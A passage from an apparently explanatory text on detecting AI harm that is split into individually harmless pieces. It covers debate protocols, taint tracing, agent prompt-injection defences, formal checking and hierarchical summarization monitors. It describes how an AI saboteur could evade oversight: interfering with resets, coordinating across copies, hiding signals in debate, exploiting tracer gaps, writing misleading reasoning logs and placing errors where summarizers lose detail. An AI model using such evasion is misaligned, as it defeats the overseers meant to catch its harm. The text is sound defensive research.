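The judge can check all five links, so picking links at random gains nothing here. If each link needed five supporting claims, the judge would have 25 claims to check, and a third level would make 125.

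An assurance that no three files combine to cause harm covers all 1,313,400 triples, so it has $\rho = 1{,}313{,}400$. Dividing the claim into stages doesn't help. If the defender keeps halving the set of triples, each split has $\rho = 2$, but it takes 21 rounds to get down to single triples, and $2^{21}$ is about 2.1 million. Claims about pairs of files would be enough for the mismatch between pounds and kilograms, but there are still 19,900 pairs.

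These numbers don't apply to the accuser. If she names a triple, she can be wrong only about that triple, and she supports her accusation with five links.

| Claim | When the claim fails | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| The five links lead to an overdose. | One link is false. | 5 |
| The files agree on the units of everything they pass on. | One of about 450 claims is false. | 450 |
| No two files combine to cause harm. | One pair is harmful. | 19,900 |
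| No three files combine to cause harm. | One triple is harmful. | 1,313,400 |

The figure of 450 comes from a different way of arguing for safety. Suppose every file lists the unit of each value it receives or passes on, and there are 250 connections where one file passes a value to another. The defender claims that each of the 200 files uses the units it lists, and that the two files at each connection list the same unit, which makes 450 claims in total. The weight form lists pounds and the dose formula lists kilograms, so the claim about their connection is false. At a minute per claim, the judge could check all 450 in seven and a half hours, compared with two and a half years for all the triples.

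This assurance covers only errors in units. It would not show that the 1,000 mg ceiling is sensible, or that the nurses enter values in the unit the form states. Each other kind of harm needs its own claims about what passes between the files, and someone has to think of that harm first.

It is even easier to make a robust accusation when harm adds up than in the overdose example. Suppose 10,000 fake clicks would be enough to show fraud and an accuser lists 50,000. The conclusion fails only if at least 40,001 of those entries are wrong, so $\rho$ is about 1.25, and checking one random entry in a false accusation finds an error about 80 per cent of the time.

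Debaters can also make a single link more robust by giving more evidence than they need. The accuser could support the claim that weights are in pounds with 30 patient records instead of one. If a majority has to point to pounds and she says that 20 do, at least five of those must be wrong for the link to fail, which gives $\rho = 4$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise recommend that an AI defending its code supply enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts any single one of them.

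### What a guarantee about debates covers

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on such guarantees. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is for an AI that does research inside an AI company. It works in an isolated data centre, for example for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer would have to show that:

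- training has taught the AI to play the debate game well;
- an AI that plays it well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases;
- continued training keeps this share small while the AI is in use;
- errors at this rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. Their case also requires arguments to be stable, because it depends on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished when they wrote.

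The last item is the hardest to apply to locally benign harm. Buhl and colleagues assume that serious harm takes a minimum number of bad actions, then calculate whether the error rate allows that many. If each of the 200 files counts as one action, an error rate of 1.5 per cent allows three bad files, which might be tolerable. But no single file in the dose program is wrong, so if each debate examines only one file, the error rate is zero even though the program causes overdoses.

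Buhl and colleagues recognise a form of this problem. Debates would check an AI's research paper for problems such as untrue claims before anyone uses it, but they note that these debates might miss statements that are true but misleading. Debating the AI's actions while it prepares the paper would help somewhat, but they say errors that are harmless individually but harmful together may need other methods.

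A guarantee for each question leaves the same gap, because it covers only the questions people ask. Suppose the hospital orders the weight form in January and the dose formula in March, and holds a debate about each. Honest debaters would rightly call each file harmless, but nobody would have asked them whether the two are safe together. The hospital could close this gap by asking in March whether the program is safe with the formula added to the files already in use, and by giving the debaters all of those files.

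Buhl and colleagues propose resetting the data centre after each task, so that the AI can't easily spread sabotage over several tasks. They concede that the AI might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system. A reset also doesn't prevent accidents, such as the January and March files using different units.

### Small choices that add up during a debate

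Small effects can also add up within a debate that reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater who argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence that suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about. In the dose program, an accuser who needs records with weights in pounds could take them all from one nurse. Every record would be genuine and the verdict correct, but the judge might end up blaming the nurse.

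Holland and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a debate protocol from 2024. One debater works through a long computation and at each step states the probability that the next digit is a 1. The opponent can challenge any of these numbers, and the judge checks it by sampling. Sampling is inexact, so the check has to tolerate small errors, and the debater can shift every number slightly up or slightly down to signal the answer to some other question.

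They show that small enough shifts hardly affect who wins. If the shift $\Delta$ stays below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is at least 150 and here measures how precise the numbers must be, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives "yes". Meanwhile, over $T$ steps, the judge's information about the other question grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until she has learned a substantial part of the answer.

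For $d = 150$, the shift must stay below 1/2,400, and $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so the proven leak is slow. A debate in ordinary language probably leaves much more room for hints, since the debater chooses whole sentences and examples, but the proof doesn't cover such debates. The proof also covers only how much information the judge receives, not whether she notices it or is misled by it.

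As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over the last $W$ steps as well as the error at a single step. A debater who keeps up a shift of at least $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ then wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time. A window of 256 steps is enough to expose a shift of $1/(16d)$, and exposing a shift half that size takes 1,024 steps. The judge has to check every step in the window instead of one, and the test catches only a shift that stays in the same direction.

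## Tracing data from piece to piece

An accuser must find the files that belong in a short chain before laying it out. *Dataflow tracing* automates this search. A tracing program, or tracer, follows a value from where it enters, the *source*, to where it has an effect, the *sink*, and reports the route. In the dose program, the source is the box where the nurse types a weight, and the sink is the line that calculates the dose.

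The tracer works as follows:

1. It attaches a mark to every value that comes from a source.
2. When the program copies a marked value, the tracer marks the copy too. When the program calculates with a marked value, a rule determines the mark of the result.
3. The tracer carries the marks along when one function calls another or one file passes a value to another.
4. If the program checks or converts a value in the required way, the tracer removes or changes the mark.
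5. If a value reaches a sink with a mark that the sink doesn't accept, the tracer reports the path.

Security engineers often use a single mark, *tainted*, for data that an outsider could have chosen, and call the method *taint analysis*. But a mark can record anything about a value, including its unit.

### Pounds meet kilograms

To trace units through the dose program, someone first has to tell the tracer two things that the code leaves out: the nurses type pounds, and the 10 in the dose formula means 10 mg per kilogram. The trace for an entry of 44 then looks like this:

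| Step | Number | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse types a weight. | 44 | pounds |
| The weight form saves it. | 44 | pounds |
| The dose formula reads it. | 44 | pounds |
| The formula multiplies it by 10 mg per kilogram. | 440 | mg × pounds / kilograms |
| The third file compares the result with 1,000 mg. | 440 | mg × pounds / kilograms |

If the weight were in kilograms, the kilograms would cancel and leave milligrams. Pounds don't cancel, so the tracer reports a conflict at the multiplication. It reports another at the ceiling, where the program compares a number in milligrams with one that isn't. The odd-looking mark also shows how to correct the dose. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so the correct dose is 440 divided by 2.2, or about 200 mg.

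The tracer also gives the right answer for the other three versions of the program. If only the weight form or only the dose formula converts, the mark changes to kilograms before the multiplication and there is no conflict. If both convert, the second conversion is meant for pounds but receives kilograms, and the tracer reports the mismatch.

Tracing can also narrow 200 files to three. Suppose tracing forwards from the nurse's entry leads to 12 files, including a growth chart and a printed summary, and tracing backwards from the dose on the screen leads to 15, including a list of drugs. Only the weight form, the dose formula and the file with the ceiling turn up in both traces, so only they handle the weight on its way to becoming a dose. If the program has 250 connections between files, the tracer follows each at most once per mark, which takes far fewer steps than comparing the files in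 threes.

The trace supplies much of the five-link accusation. It shows that the form passes the number on unchanged and that the formula multiplies it by a dose per kilogram. It helps most with the claim that nothing in between converts the weight. The accuser had no line to quote for that claim, but can now show the judge every step between the form and the formula. A tracer can miss a step, so the defender should still have the chance to quote a conversion.

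The trace can't establish that the nurses enter weights in pounds, because the tracer was told this by the accuser. If the accuser is wrong, there is no conflict. The accuser still needs the five-year-old's record to prove that the nurses use pounds.

### Why marks make single steps worth checking

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the theory behind such marks. Her concern was secrecy. A program that may read a secret file could copy it, through several innocent-looking steps, into a file that anyone can open. She gave every stored item a *security class* and wrote $A \to B$ if information in class $A$ may flow into class $B$. When a program combines items, the result belongs to a combined class, written with $\oplus$. A report that draws on medical and financial records, for example, may go only to places cleared for both. If a program calculates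 a value from $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ and stores it in $b$, and $c$ stands for an item's class, the step is secure if

$$c(a_1) \oplus \cdots \oplus c(a_n) \to c(b).$$

Denning argued that if $A \to B$ and $B \to C$, then $A \to C$ must also hold. Otherwise a program could do in two permitted steps what it may not do in one. A sequence of steps is therefore secure if every step is secure, so if secret data ends up in a public file, at least one step on the way broke the rule.

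The debate about prime numbers worked because it had this property, which locally benign harm lacks. No file in the dose program is harmful, but once the values carry units, one step is visibly faulty because it puts a weight in pounds into a formula for kilograms. A judge who sees that step with the units marked can object to a single excerpt. Marking the units changes only her view of the program, and Hu and Wang likewise found that detection depends on having the right view.

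Units don't fit Denning's model exactly. She assumed that classes combine in the same way whatever the program does with the values. How units combine depends on the operation, because a program can multiply pounds by milligrams but can't sensibly add them.

### Reading the code or watching it run

A *static* tracer reads the code without running it. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) describes a static check simple enough to include in most compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. It can prove that results labeled non-confidential don't depend on confidential input. A static tracer can cover every input at once, but it may also report paths that no input ever takes. If the dose program had a separate formula for hospitals that weigh in kilograms, an imprecise static tracer would report that a weight in pounds could reach that formula, even if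 a setting prevents it.

A *dynamic* tracer tracks data while the program runs. *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (Newsome and Song, 2005) describes one called TaintCheck, built to detect attacks over the internet. TaintCheck marks data that arrives from the network and follows it through each instruction that copies it or calculates with it. It raises an alarm if the program uses marked data to decide which instruction to run next, or as a template for printing text, because attackers use both to take over programs. Each mark can point to the one it came from, so an engineer can trace an alarm back to the input that caused it.

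TaintCheck detected every attack that Newsome and Song tried, including attacks on three real servers. It raised no false alarms when they replayed 158,855 genuine queries to a server that looks up internet addresses. But it was slow. Compressing a package of files took 305 seconds instead of 8.2, though Newsome and Song had not yet optimised the prototype.

For the dose program, a dynamic trace of the entry 44 would produce the table above, showing that the path can occur. But a dynamic trace covers only the entries that someone tries. If the AI had limited the overdose to children whose records come from another hospital, a dynamic trace of ordinary patients would not find it, though a static trace might.

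### Tracing through separately written parts

Tracing is most useful when different people wrote the parts, or when an AI wrote them at different times. Android apps are a good test because Android calls pieces of an app whenever the user opens a screen or presses a button, rather than running the app from beginning to end. Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues (2014) built *FlowDroid*, a static tracer that models the order in which Android can make these calls. They tested it on DroidBench, their own collection of test apps with data leaks. It found 93 per cent of the leaks (its *recall*), and 86 per cent of its reports were genuine (its *precision*).

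FlowDroid reduces false alarms by keeping apart things that a cruder tracer would merge. In the dose program, a tracer like FlowDroid would distinguish a child's weight from the height in the same record, and one child's record from another's. It would treat calls to the same function from different files separately. It would also track the order of steps, so a weight would lose the mark "pounds" once the program converted it.

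Someone still has to specify what the tracer should look for. CodeQL, a widely used tool for analysing code, comes with ready-made searches. *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023) describes one that looks for confidential data in log files. It chooses which data to trace by matching variable names against hand-written patterns. Such a pattern can match a variable called "password", but it can't show that a variable called "weight" holds a value in pounds.

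IRIS, a system from 2024, uses a language model to infer which functions are sources and which are sinks. CodeQL then traces the paths between them, and the model reviews those paths for false alarms, according to *vEcho* (2026). *Less Is More* (2026) reports that, on a collection of security flaws in Java programs, IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 flaws and CodeQL alone found 27. IRIS also raised fewer false alarms. *Less Is More* attributes this success partly to the model's narrow role, since the model never writes the searches.

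The division of labour makes sense because the two tools have different strengths. *ARQ* (2026) points out that systems using only a language model mostly examine one function or a few files. Static analysis can cover a whole project. A tracer also picks out the surrounding code that matters. When Li and colleagues attached all the surrounding code, older code models became less accurate.

*vEcho*, which presents a rival tool, objects that the model in IRIS reviews each path in isolation. In the dose program, the model would see the form and the formula but not the record that gives a five-year-old's weight as "44", so it might dismiss the conflict as a false alarm. An accuser in a debate can quote that record alongside the path.

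### Tracing information through an agent's actions

An AI agent that reads web pages and sends emails also moves information from sources to sinks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of work on agents' records, describes several systems that apply Denning's idea to agents. These systems mainly defend against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or an email. But data is harder to trace through an agent than through a program, because the agent rewrites what it reads. It might turn the number 44, which a program would copy unchanged, into "an average weight for a child of seven".

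Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, distinguish three ways in which information from a source can affect an action:

- **The content reappears in other words.** An agent reads a confidential note about a patient's cancer treatment and paraphrases it in a memo.
- **The source changes a decision.** A search result says that all results must go to an outside address before the agent runs any code, and the agent sends them there.
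- **The information passes through memory.** An agent saves a financial forecast in one session and uses it in a report three days later.

The tracer NeuroTaint works from a log of everything the agent read, did and wrote as its reasoning. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the marks with it. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, it checks whether text from a marked source appears in the action. It starts with a quick search for a unique code that it appended to the source, then looks for copied wording and similar meaning. If it finds nothing, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have done the same if the source had contained something neutral, such as "No relevant information found".

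Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios, in half of which information from a source affects a sensitive action. They compared it with FIDES, an earlier system that mainly checks whether a route exists from a source to a sink.

| | Real flows found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between NeuroTaint and FIDES. Cai and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves, with NeuroTaint's three kinds of flow in mind. The scenarios cover 20 software frameworks for building agents, and FIDES flagged nothing in four of them, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. On two existing tests of unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same. FIDES's false alarms are still informative. It flagged about half of the harmless scenarios, because an agent that reads web pages and then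 writes a report has a path from the pages to the report even if no confidential data moves along it.

In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, the agent had repeatedly reworded the information or retrieved it from memory later, leaving too little of the original to recognise. In the other three, the source had changed a decision but left hardly any trace in the action.

A flow isn't necessarily harmful, so Cai and colleagues also had language models review the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged and decide which to block. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini also dismissed all the false alarms, but kept only 126 of the real ones. A debate judge would have a similar task, but with the advantage of hearing both sides.

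These results concern an honest agent that an outsider deceives. If the agent itself is the saboteur, it may have written the reasoning in its log to hide the sabotage. A judge can then rely only on the parts of the trace that are based on the agent's recorded actions, and only if software outside the agent's control recorded them.

Traces may also help a judge weaker than the agent. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested six weaker judges with automatically generated notes on how an agent's actions connect and which of them look risky or unauthorised. With these notes, all six were better at telling harmful records from harmless ones.

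### Combining small facts by logic

A trace shows how values move, but not whether the result breaks a rule. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses software to check that. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who designed the spa booking.) In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the arrival day. The agent books a $450 flight that leaves New York on 15 March and lands on 16 March, then books a hotel for $300 from 15 March. Each booking looks fine on its own, but the traveller pays for a night before she arrives.

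FormalJudge handles the case in four steps:

1. A language model turns the user's request into rules and a list of the facts needed to check them.
2. Software reads facts such as prices and dates directly from the record. The model answers the remaining questions one at a time, from the relevant part of the record.
3. FormalJudge writes the facts and rules in Dafny, a programming language designed for mathematical proofs.
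4. Z3, a program that solves logical problems, checks whether the facts satisfy every rule.

The total of $750 satisfies the budget rule, but the hotel starts before the flight lands, so FormalJudge rejects the trip.

Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with other ways of using the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, as a judge. The model judged the records of seven AI agents on three tests covering unsafe behaviour, everyday tasks with many conditions, and agents that fake results. The table gives the average percentage accuracy across the seven agents.

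| Test | Judge alone | Judge with a well-organised record | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 59.9 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 66.2 | 67.3 | 69.8 | 74.8 |
| Faked results | 65.4 | 73.9 | 74.7 | 93.7 |

Organising the record helped only a little on the everyday tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the judge has more trouble combining facts correctly than finding them. In a further experiment on faked results, a small model using FormalJudge was more than 90 per cent accurate at judging agents built on a model ten times its size. The logical check doesn't use the agent's explanations, so a persuasive agent can't use them to change the verdict.

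But "accuracy" here means agreement with the majority vote of three AI models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. If these models all tended to miss harm that spans several actions, the scores would not reveal it.

A proof is also unreliable if its rules are wrong. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the arrival day, but the formal rule in the example only requires it to start on that day or later. A booking from 20 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a hotel for four nights. Zhou and colleagues say that most of the remaining errors come from translating requests into rules or from extracting the facts.

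A debate could help with these errors. For the dose program, the facts would be that the form supplies pounds, the formula needs kilograms, and nothing converts one to the other. The rule would be that the two units must match. The software can then check whether the accusation follows from the facts and the rule. The accuser and defender can argue about whether each fact is true and whether the rule expresses what the hospital needs, and the pharmacist can judge both questions without reading code.

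### Choosing what to trace

A tracer finds only the kinds of problem it has marks for. If nobody had marked the 10 in the dose formula as milligrams per kilogram, the tracer would have treated it as a plain number and found nothing wrong with the multiplication. Some flaws are also hard to express as a value reaching the wrong place. According to *ARQ*, taint analysis can't do the reasoning about computer memory needed to find most kinds of flaw in C and C++ programs.

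The accuser can suggest what to trace. An AI that has read many medical programs may suspect mistakes with units, dates or currencies, or mixed-up patients, and can run a separate trace for each. Tracing 20 kinds of mark through the program's 250 connections would take at most 5,000 steps. The defender can dispute the accuser's choices, for example by showing that the nurses type kilograms. If neither debater thinks of the right mark, the traces will miss the harm.

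### False alarms in large programs

Marks tend to spread. If every result that depends on a child's weight inherits the mark, the mark reaches the growth chart, then the ward's average weight, and then a report on how much food the kitchen should order. Most of these paths are harmless. Suppose a tracer wrongly reports a conflict at 1 per cent of the connections. It raises two or three false alarms in a program with 250 connections and about 100 in one with 10,000, even if each program contains just one real error.

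A debate can reduce the judge's work because the accuser has to choose one path and loses if the data doesn't follow it. The defender might reply that a setting at this hospital switches off a part of the program on that path, and the judge then has only that fact to check.

The defender may also argue that the program checks the value before using it. Newsome and Song faced this situation when a program used outside data in a risky way after making sure it was safe. They considered configuring the tracer to ignore the alarm or to remove the mark immediately after the check. They preferred removing the mark, because the tracer would mark the value again if an attacker changed it after the check. A defender who points to a check should therefore also show that nothing changes the value afterwards.

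### Influence without a visible path

Information can affect a result without becoming part of it. Suppose the program replaced the dose formula with a list: 440 mg for a weight of 44, 450 mg for a weight of 45, and so on. The child would get the same overdose, but TaintCheck would leave the number 440 unmarked because the program took it from its own list instead of calculating it from the weight. Newsome and Song describe this gap but chose not to close it, because programs constantly make decisions based on outside data and the two researchers saw no reliable way to tell an attack from normal use.

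Denning called this *implicit flow* and showed that it can occur even when the program changes nothing. If a program sets $b$ to 0 only when $a$ is 0, and $b$ starts as some other number, finding $b$ unchanged reveals that $a$ wasn't 0. Her rule therefore covers everything a decision *might* change. This catches implicit flows, but it also marks more data and so can add to the false alarms.

A mark can also be lost when data is stored. Newsome and Song mention a news server that wrote data from the network to a file and read it back later. By default, TaintCheck treats data from files as trusted, so the data would come back without its mark. The same could happen if the dose program stored weights in a database between visits. An AI that knew how the hospital's tracer worked could deliberately exploit any of these gaps.

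An accuser can get around them by changing the input and watching the output. If entering 44 gives 440 mg and entering 20 gives 200 mg, the weight influences the dose, whatever path it takes. For a record of past actions, the accuser can instead ask NeuroTaint's question about a neutral source, but the answer is only a language model's prediction.

NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time. If two web pages each told an agent to forward a file, removing either page would change nothing, so neither would appear to be the cause. The same is true of each click in the click farm. An accuser who suspects several sources can ask what would have happened without any of them.

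### Reports and plans

Code has exact rules for how a value passes from one line to the next, but reports and plans don't. A tracer can instead compare meanings, as NeuroTaint does, to find the log entry behind each sentence of a report. In the misleading report on testing the dose program, every sentence has a genuine log entry behind it, so the tracer would flag nothing. The accuser still has to use the entries' dates to show that the report's order of events is misleading.

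Sometimes the harm happens because information did not reach a decision it should have affected. In the spa booking, the advice in Mei Lin's record should have stopped the agent from choosing a 40 °C hot tub. A tracer that looks for forbidden flows finds none, because the agent is allowed to read the record and make bookings. The accuser has to add the requirement that advice about a client's health must reach any decision about her treatment. A trace can then support the accusation by showing no path from the advice to the booking. The defender can refute the accusation by quoting a step in which the agent took the advice into account, such as by asking the spa to lower the temperature.

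## Judging from summaries of the whole output

A tracing program follows only the kinds of value that someone told it to mark. A reader who could survey the whole dose program might notice a mismatch that nobody had thought to trace, but the pharmacist has no time to read 200 files and can't read code. *Hierarchical summarization* would give her a short text in plain language. An AI summarizes each piece, then summarizes the summaries, and repeats this until the result is short enough for one person to read.

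### From novels to records of computer use

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea to whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They wanted people to be able to supervise an AI on a task that takes too long to check. Their GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, but the training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so software split each book into sections. The model summarized each section, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. Each round was meant to shorten the text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length.

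To rate a summary during training, a person had to read only the text the model had just summarized. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting ratings of whole-book summaries directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per rating. A reader who doubts an isolated fact in the final summary can also trace it through the lower-level summaries to the original passage.

People who had read the books gave 6 out of 7 to just over 5 per cent of the best model's whole-book summaries, but on average rated its summaries well below those written by people. The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any single round, because errors from every round end up in the final text.

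In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues described how Anthropic had adapted the method to watch for misuse of its AI, Claude, when customers let it operate a computer:

1. A language model reads one interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes a summary of a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.
2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports what the user was doing and what harm it might cause.
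3. It grades the harm, using written definitions and examples of each grade. Staff use the grades to decide which reports to review.
4. It cites typical interactions, so that a person can check the report against the originals.

If 300 interactions contain 200,000 tokens each, they total 60 million tokens. Summarizing each interaction in 300 tokens reduces this to 90,000, which one model can read at once.

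Monitors that check each interaction separately usually reduce it to a score, and they miss a click farm because every score is low. A summary keeps a description of what the user did, so the repetition becomes visible. The summarizer can also report things its instructions don't mention. In Anthropic's system, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way.

The method suits harm that adds up, because no single summary has to be complete. If a tenth of the summaries left out the clicks on advertisements, the rest would still show the pattern. The method suits the dose program less well, since losing one detail can hide the overdose.

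### What the quality check measured

The model that writes the second-level report sees only the first-level summaries, so those summaries have to be right. Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared some of them with the original interactions, which came from real use and from internal tests. On a scale of "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" and "No", they rated 96 per cent of these summaries at least "Mostly" for accuracy and 98 per cent at least "Mostly" for completeness, which Sumers and colleagues considered sufficient for judging harm.

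A summary rated "Mostly" can have minor gaps. If a summary of the weight form left out the word "pounds", a rater could easily take that for a minor gap, because the rater compares one summary with one original, and the word's importance becomes clear only beside the dose formula. A judge who rules on one excerpt at a time has the same problem. Wu and colleagues' training had this weakness too, since people rated each summary only against the text directly below it. Summaries can therefore score high for completeness while leaving out every unit in the program.

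The check also covered only first-level summaries. Sumers and colleagues call the second-level summaries "harder to measure" because these contain broader inferences. If a reviewer agreed that a second-level summary pointed to abuse, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The random sample guards against a summarizer that cites only what supports its report. Sumers and colleagues say the second-level summaries proved highly reliable, but they publish no figures.

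This procedure is better for checking reports of harm than for finding harm that the summaries missed, because reviewers had no reason to open the originals when a second-level summary omitted the harm. Sumers and colleagues also report no test in which someone deliberately split harm into harmless-looking parts.

### How accurate summaries lose the overdose

An AI might summarize the three files behind the overdose like this:

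- **Weight form:** stores the child's weight.
- **Dose formula:** computes the dose from the weight.
- **Dose limit:** limits the dose.

All three summaries are accurate, and together they describe a sensible program. But they describe all four versions of the program equally well, sound or harmful. They cover the right files to compare but leave out the one fact that would make the comparison useful. A judge who reads only these summaries can't do better than guessing, however carefully she compares them.

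A summarizer can also fill in a missing fact incorrectly. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a man in *Pride and Prejudice* asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he means for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. Similarly, because medical software usually works in kilograms, an AI might wrongly write "stores the child's weight in kilograms". That would be worse than omitting the unit, because the judge would see two matching units and stop looking.

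More levels mean more chances to lose a detail. Suppose the judge needs to know that the form stores pounds, that the formula expects kilograms, and that the limit lets 440 mg through. If each detail survives a summary with probability $p$, and the losses are independent, then $k$ details all survive $L$ levels with probability

$$p^{kL}.$$

For three details and $p = 0.9$, this is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ after one level and $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ after two.

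| Chance that one detail survives one summary | All three survive one level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 39% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 63% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 91% |

Real losses are probably not independent. A summarizer that treats units as trivial, for example, will drop all of them. If the details survive or disappear together, the chance of having all three is 90 per cent after one level and 81 per cent after two. These chances are higher than with independent losses, but the same kind of fact is lost every time. An AI that plans sabotage could choose a mismatch in whatever the summarizer tends to leave out.

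How the files are grouped also matters. Suppose the AI summarizes each of the 200 files and then merges the summaries in ten groups of 20. If the weight form is in a group about patients and the dose formula is in a group about drugs, both units have to be kept in the file summaries and again in the group summaries before anyone sees them together. If both files are in the same group, the model that merges their summaries can detect and report the conflict. So it would help to group files that pass data to each other, which a tracer can identify, rather than files that share a folder.

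Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which many small details gradually suggest love or resentment between two characters. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, although together they form a main theme of the book. They also mention mystery novels, where an early detail becomes important only later. Choosing which details to keep therefore requires knowledge of the rest of the story.

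One of their results suggests that an extra level of summarizing may lose useful information. They had a separate model answer questions about books and films from the summaries alone, and scored its answers by how closely the wording matched the correct answers. With their largest fully trained model, the score was 21.0 when the answering model read the summaries one level below the top, and 18.5 when it read only the final summary. The lower summaries were also longer, so the difference reflects length as well as the extra level.

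*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) turns such questions into a general measure of how much a summary loses. An AI breaks a text into a hierarchy from main points to details and writes multiple-choice questions for each level. Another model then tries to answer them from a summary. The hospital could check its summaries this way by asking for the unit of every stored value, but somebody would first have to think of asking about units.

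### Stating what each piece takes in and gives out

A summary keeps the mismatch visible if it has to state what each file takes in, gives out, assumes and changes, with units:

| File | Takes in | Gives out | Assumes | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight form | The number a nurse types | A weight in pounds | Nurses type pounds | Saves the number in the child's record |
| Dose formula | A weight in kilograms | A dose in mg | The right dose is 10 mg per kilogram | Nothing |
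| Dose limit | A dose in mg | The same dose, or a block above 1,000 mg | No patient needs more than 1,000 mg | Nothing |

The pharmacist can find the error in this table without reading any code, because the form outputs pounds and the formula takes kilograms. Software could make the same comparison at all 250 connections between files. The defender's assurance about units also depends on such lists.

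If the weight form contains no unit, the summarizer should write "a weight, unit not stated" rather than leave the field empty or guess, so that the judge knows to ask a nurse about the unit.

The same format can also work when the AI combines files into groups. In a group's summary, the AI can leave out a value that passes between two of the files if their units agree. It must report any disagreement within the group and keep the unit of every value that enters or leaves the group. The summary of the patient files would then still include "gives out a weight in pounds", and the summary of the drug files would still include "takes in a weight in kilograms".

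A program of this size may not need a second level. At 40 words per file, the 200 summaries come to 8,000 words, which the pharmacist could read in less than an hour. With 10,000 files, she would have to rely on merged summaries.

The format preserves only the kinds of fact it has a place for, so it would keep units, dates and currencies but probably not a theme built from many faint hints. The column for assumptions can also grow too long to manage, as the list of findings from Liu and Böhme's tool did.

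Another fix is to let the model look at the original again when it merges summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tried this on legal documents and stories of more than 100,000 tokens. It supplied source passages by picking out key sentences, by searching for passages related to the summaries, or by having the summaries carry references to the text. With Llama 3.1 models, the final summaries were more faithful to the source than with plain merging. For the dose program, the search would have to return the line with the unit, but a summary that reads "stores the child's weight" doesn't mention a unit.

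Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the table above in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* Their software divides a program's code into records, each containing a condition, an operation and its result. Each record points to the lines it came from, and the software links records whose code is related. It builds the records without a language model, so persuasive comments in the code can't influence them at this stage.

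In one of their tests, SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program that contradicted its written requirements. For example, they made software that scores answers accept a similar meaning instead of requiring an exact match. The programs still passed their existing tests after every change. Eight language models then looked for the changes, either with direct access to the program or with the help of the records. On all three measures, every model did at least as well with the records. The best score was still only 0.73 out of 1.

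SilentSwap resembles locally benign harm because a changed line can look correct until someone compares it with the requirements. But the models didn't have to work out which document to compare the code with, while the judge of the dose program has to discover that the form and the formula need to be compared. The models could also read the original lines, so the results support using records as a guide to the code but don't show that a judge could rely on records alone.

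### A test on agents that control computers

Summaries have also helped AI monitors recognise harmful tasks. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the CUAHarm test. They asked AI agents to carry out 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or installing a hidden user account, on an isolated computer while other language models monitored them. An ordinary monitor judged each step in turn and classed the task as harmful if it flagged any step.

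Single steps were often ambiguous. In one task, the agent copied pictures into a folder named "upload", which could be part of a backup or the first stage of a theft. A monitor shown only the commands approved them, while one also shown the agent's reasoning and the instruction to move the files "stealthily" flagged them.

In the revised version of September 2025, monitors that saw the instruction and the reasoning caught 77 per cent of the harmful tasks on average. The published rates for monitors that saw only the actions average about 65 per cent, though they exclude tasks that the agent refused immediately. Hierarchical summarization improved detection by up to 13 per cent, compared with no more than 4 per cent in the first version, from August 2025. The revision added a newer monitor, Claude 4 Sonnet, which gained more from the summaries than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

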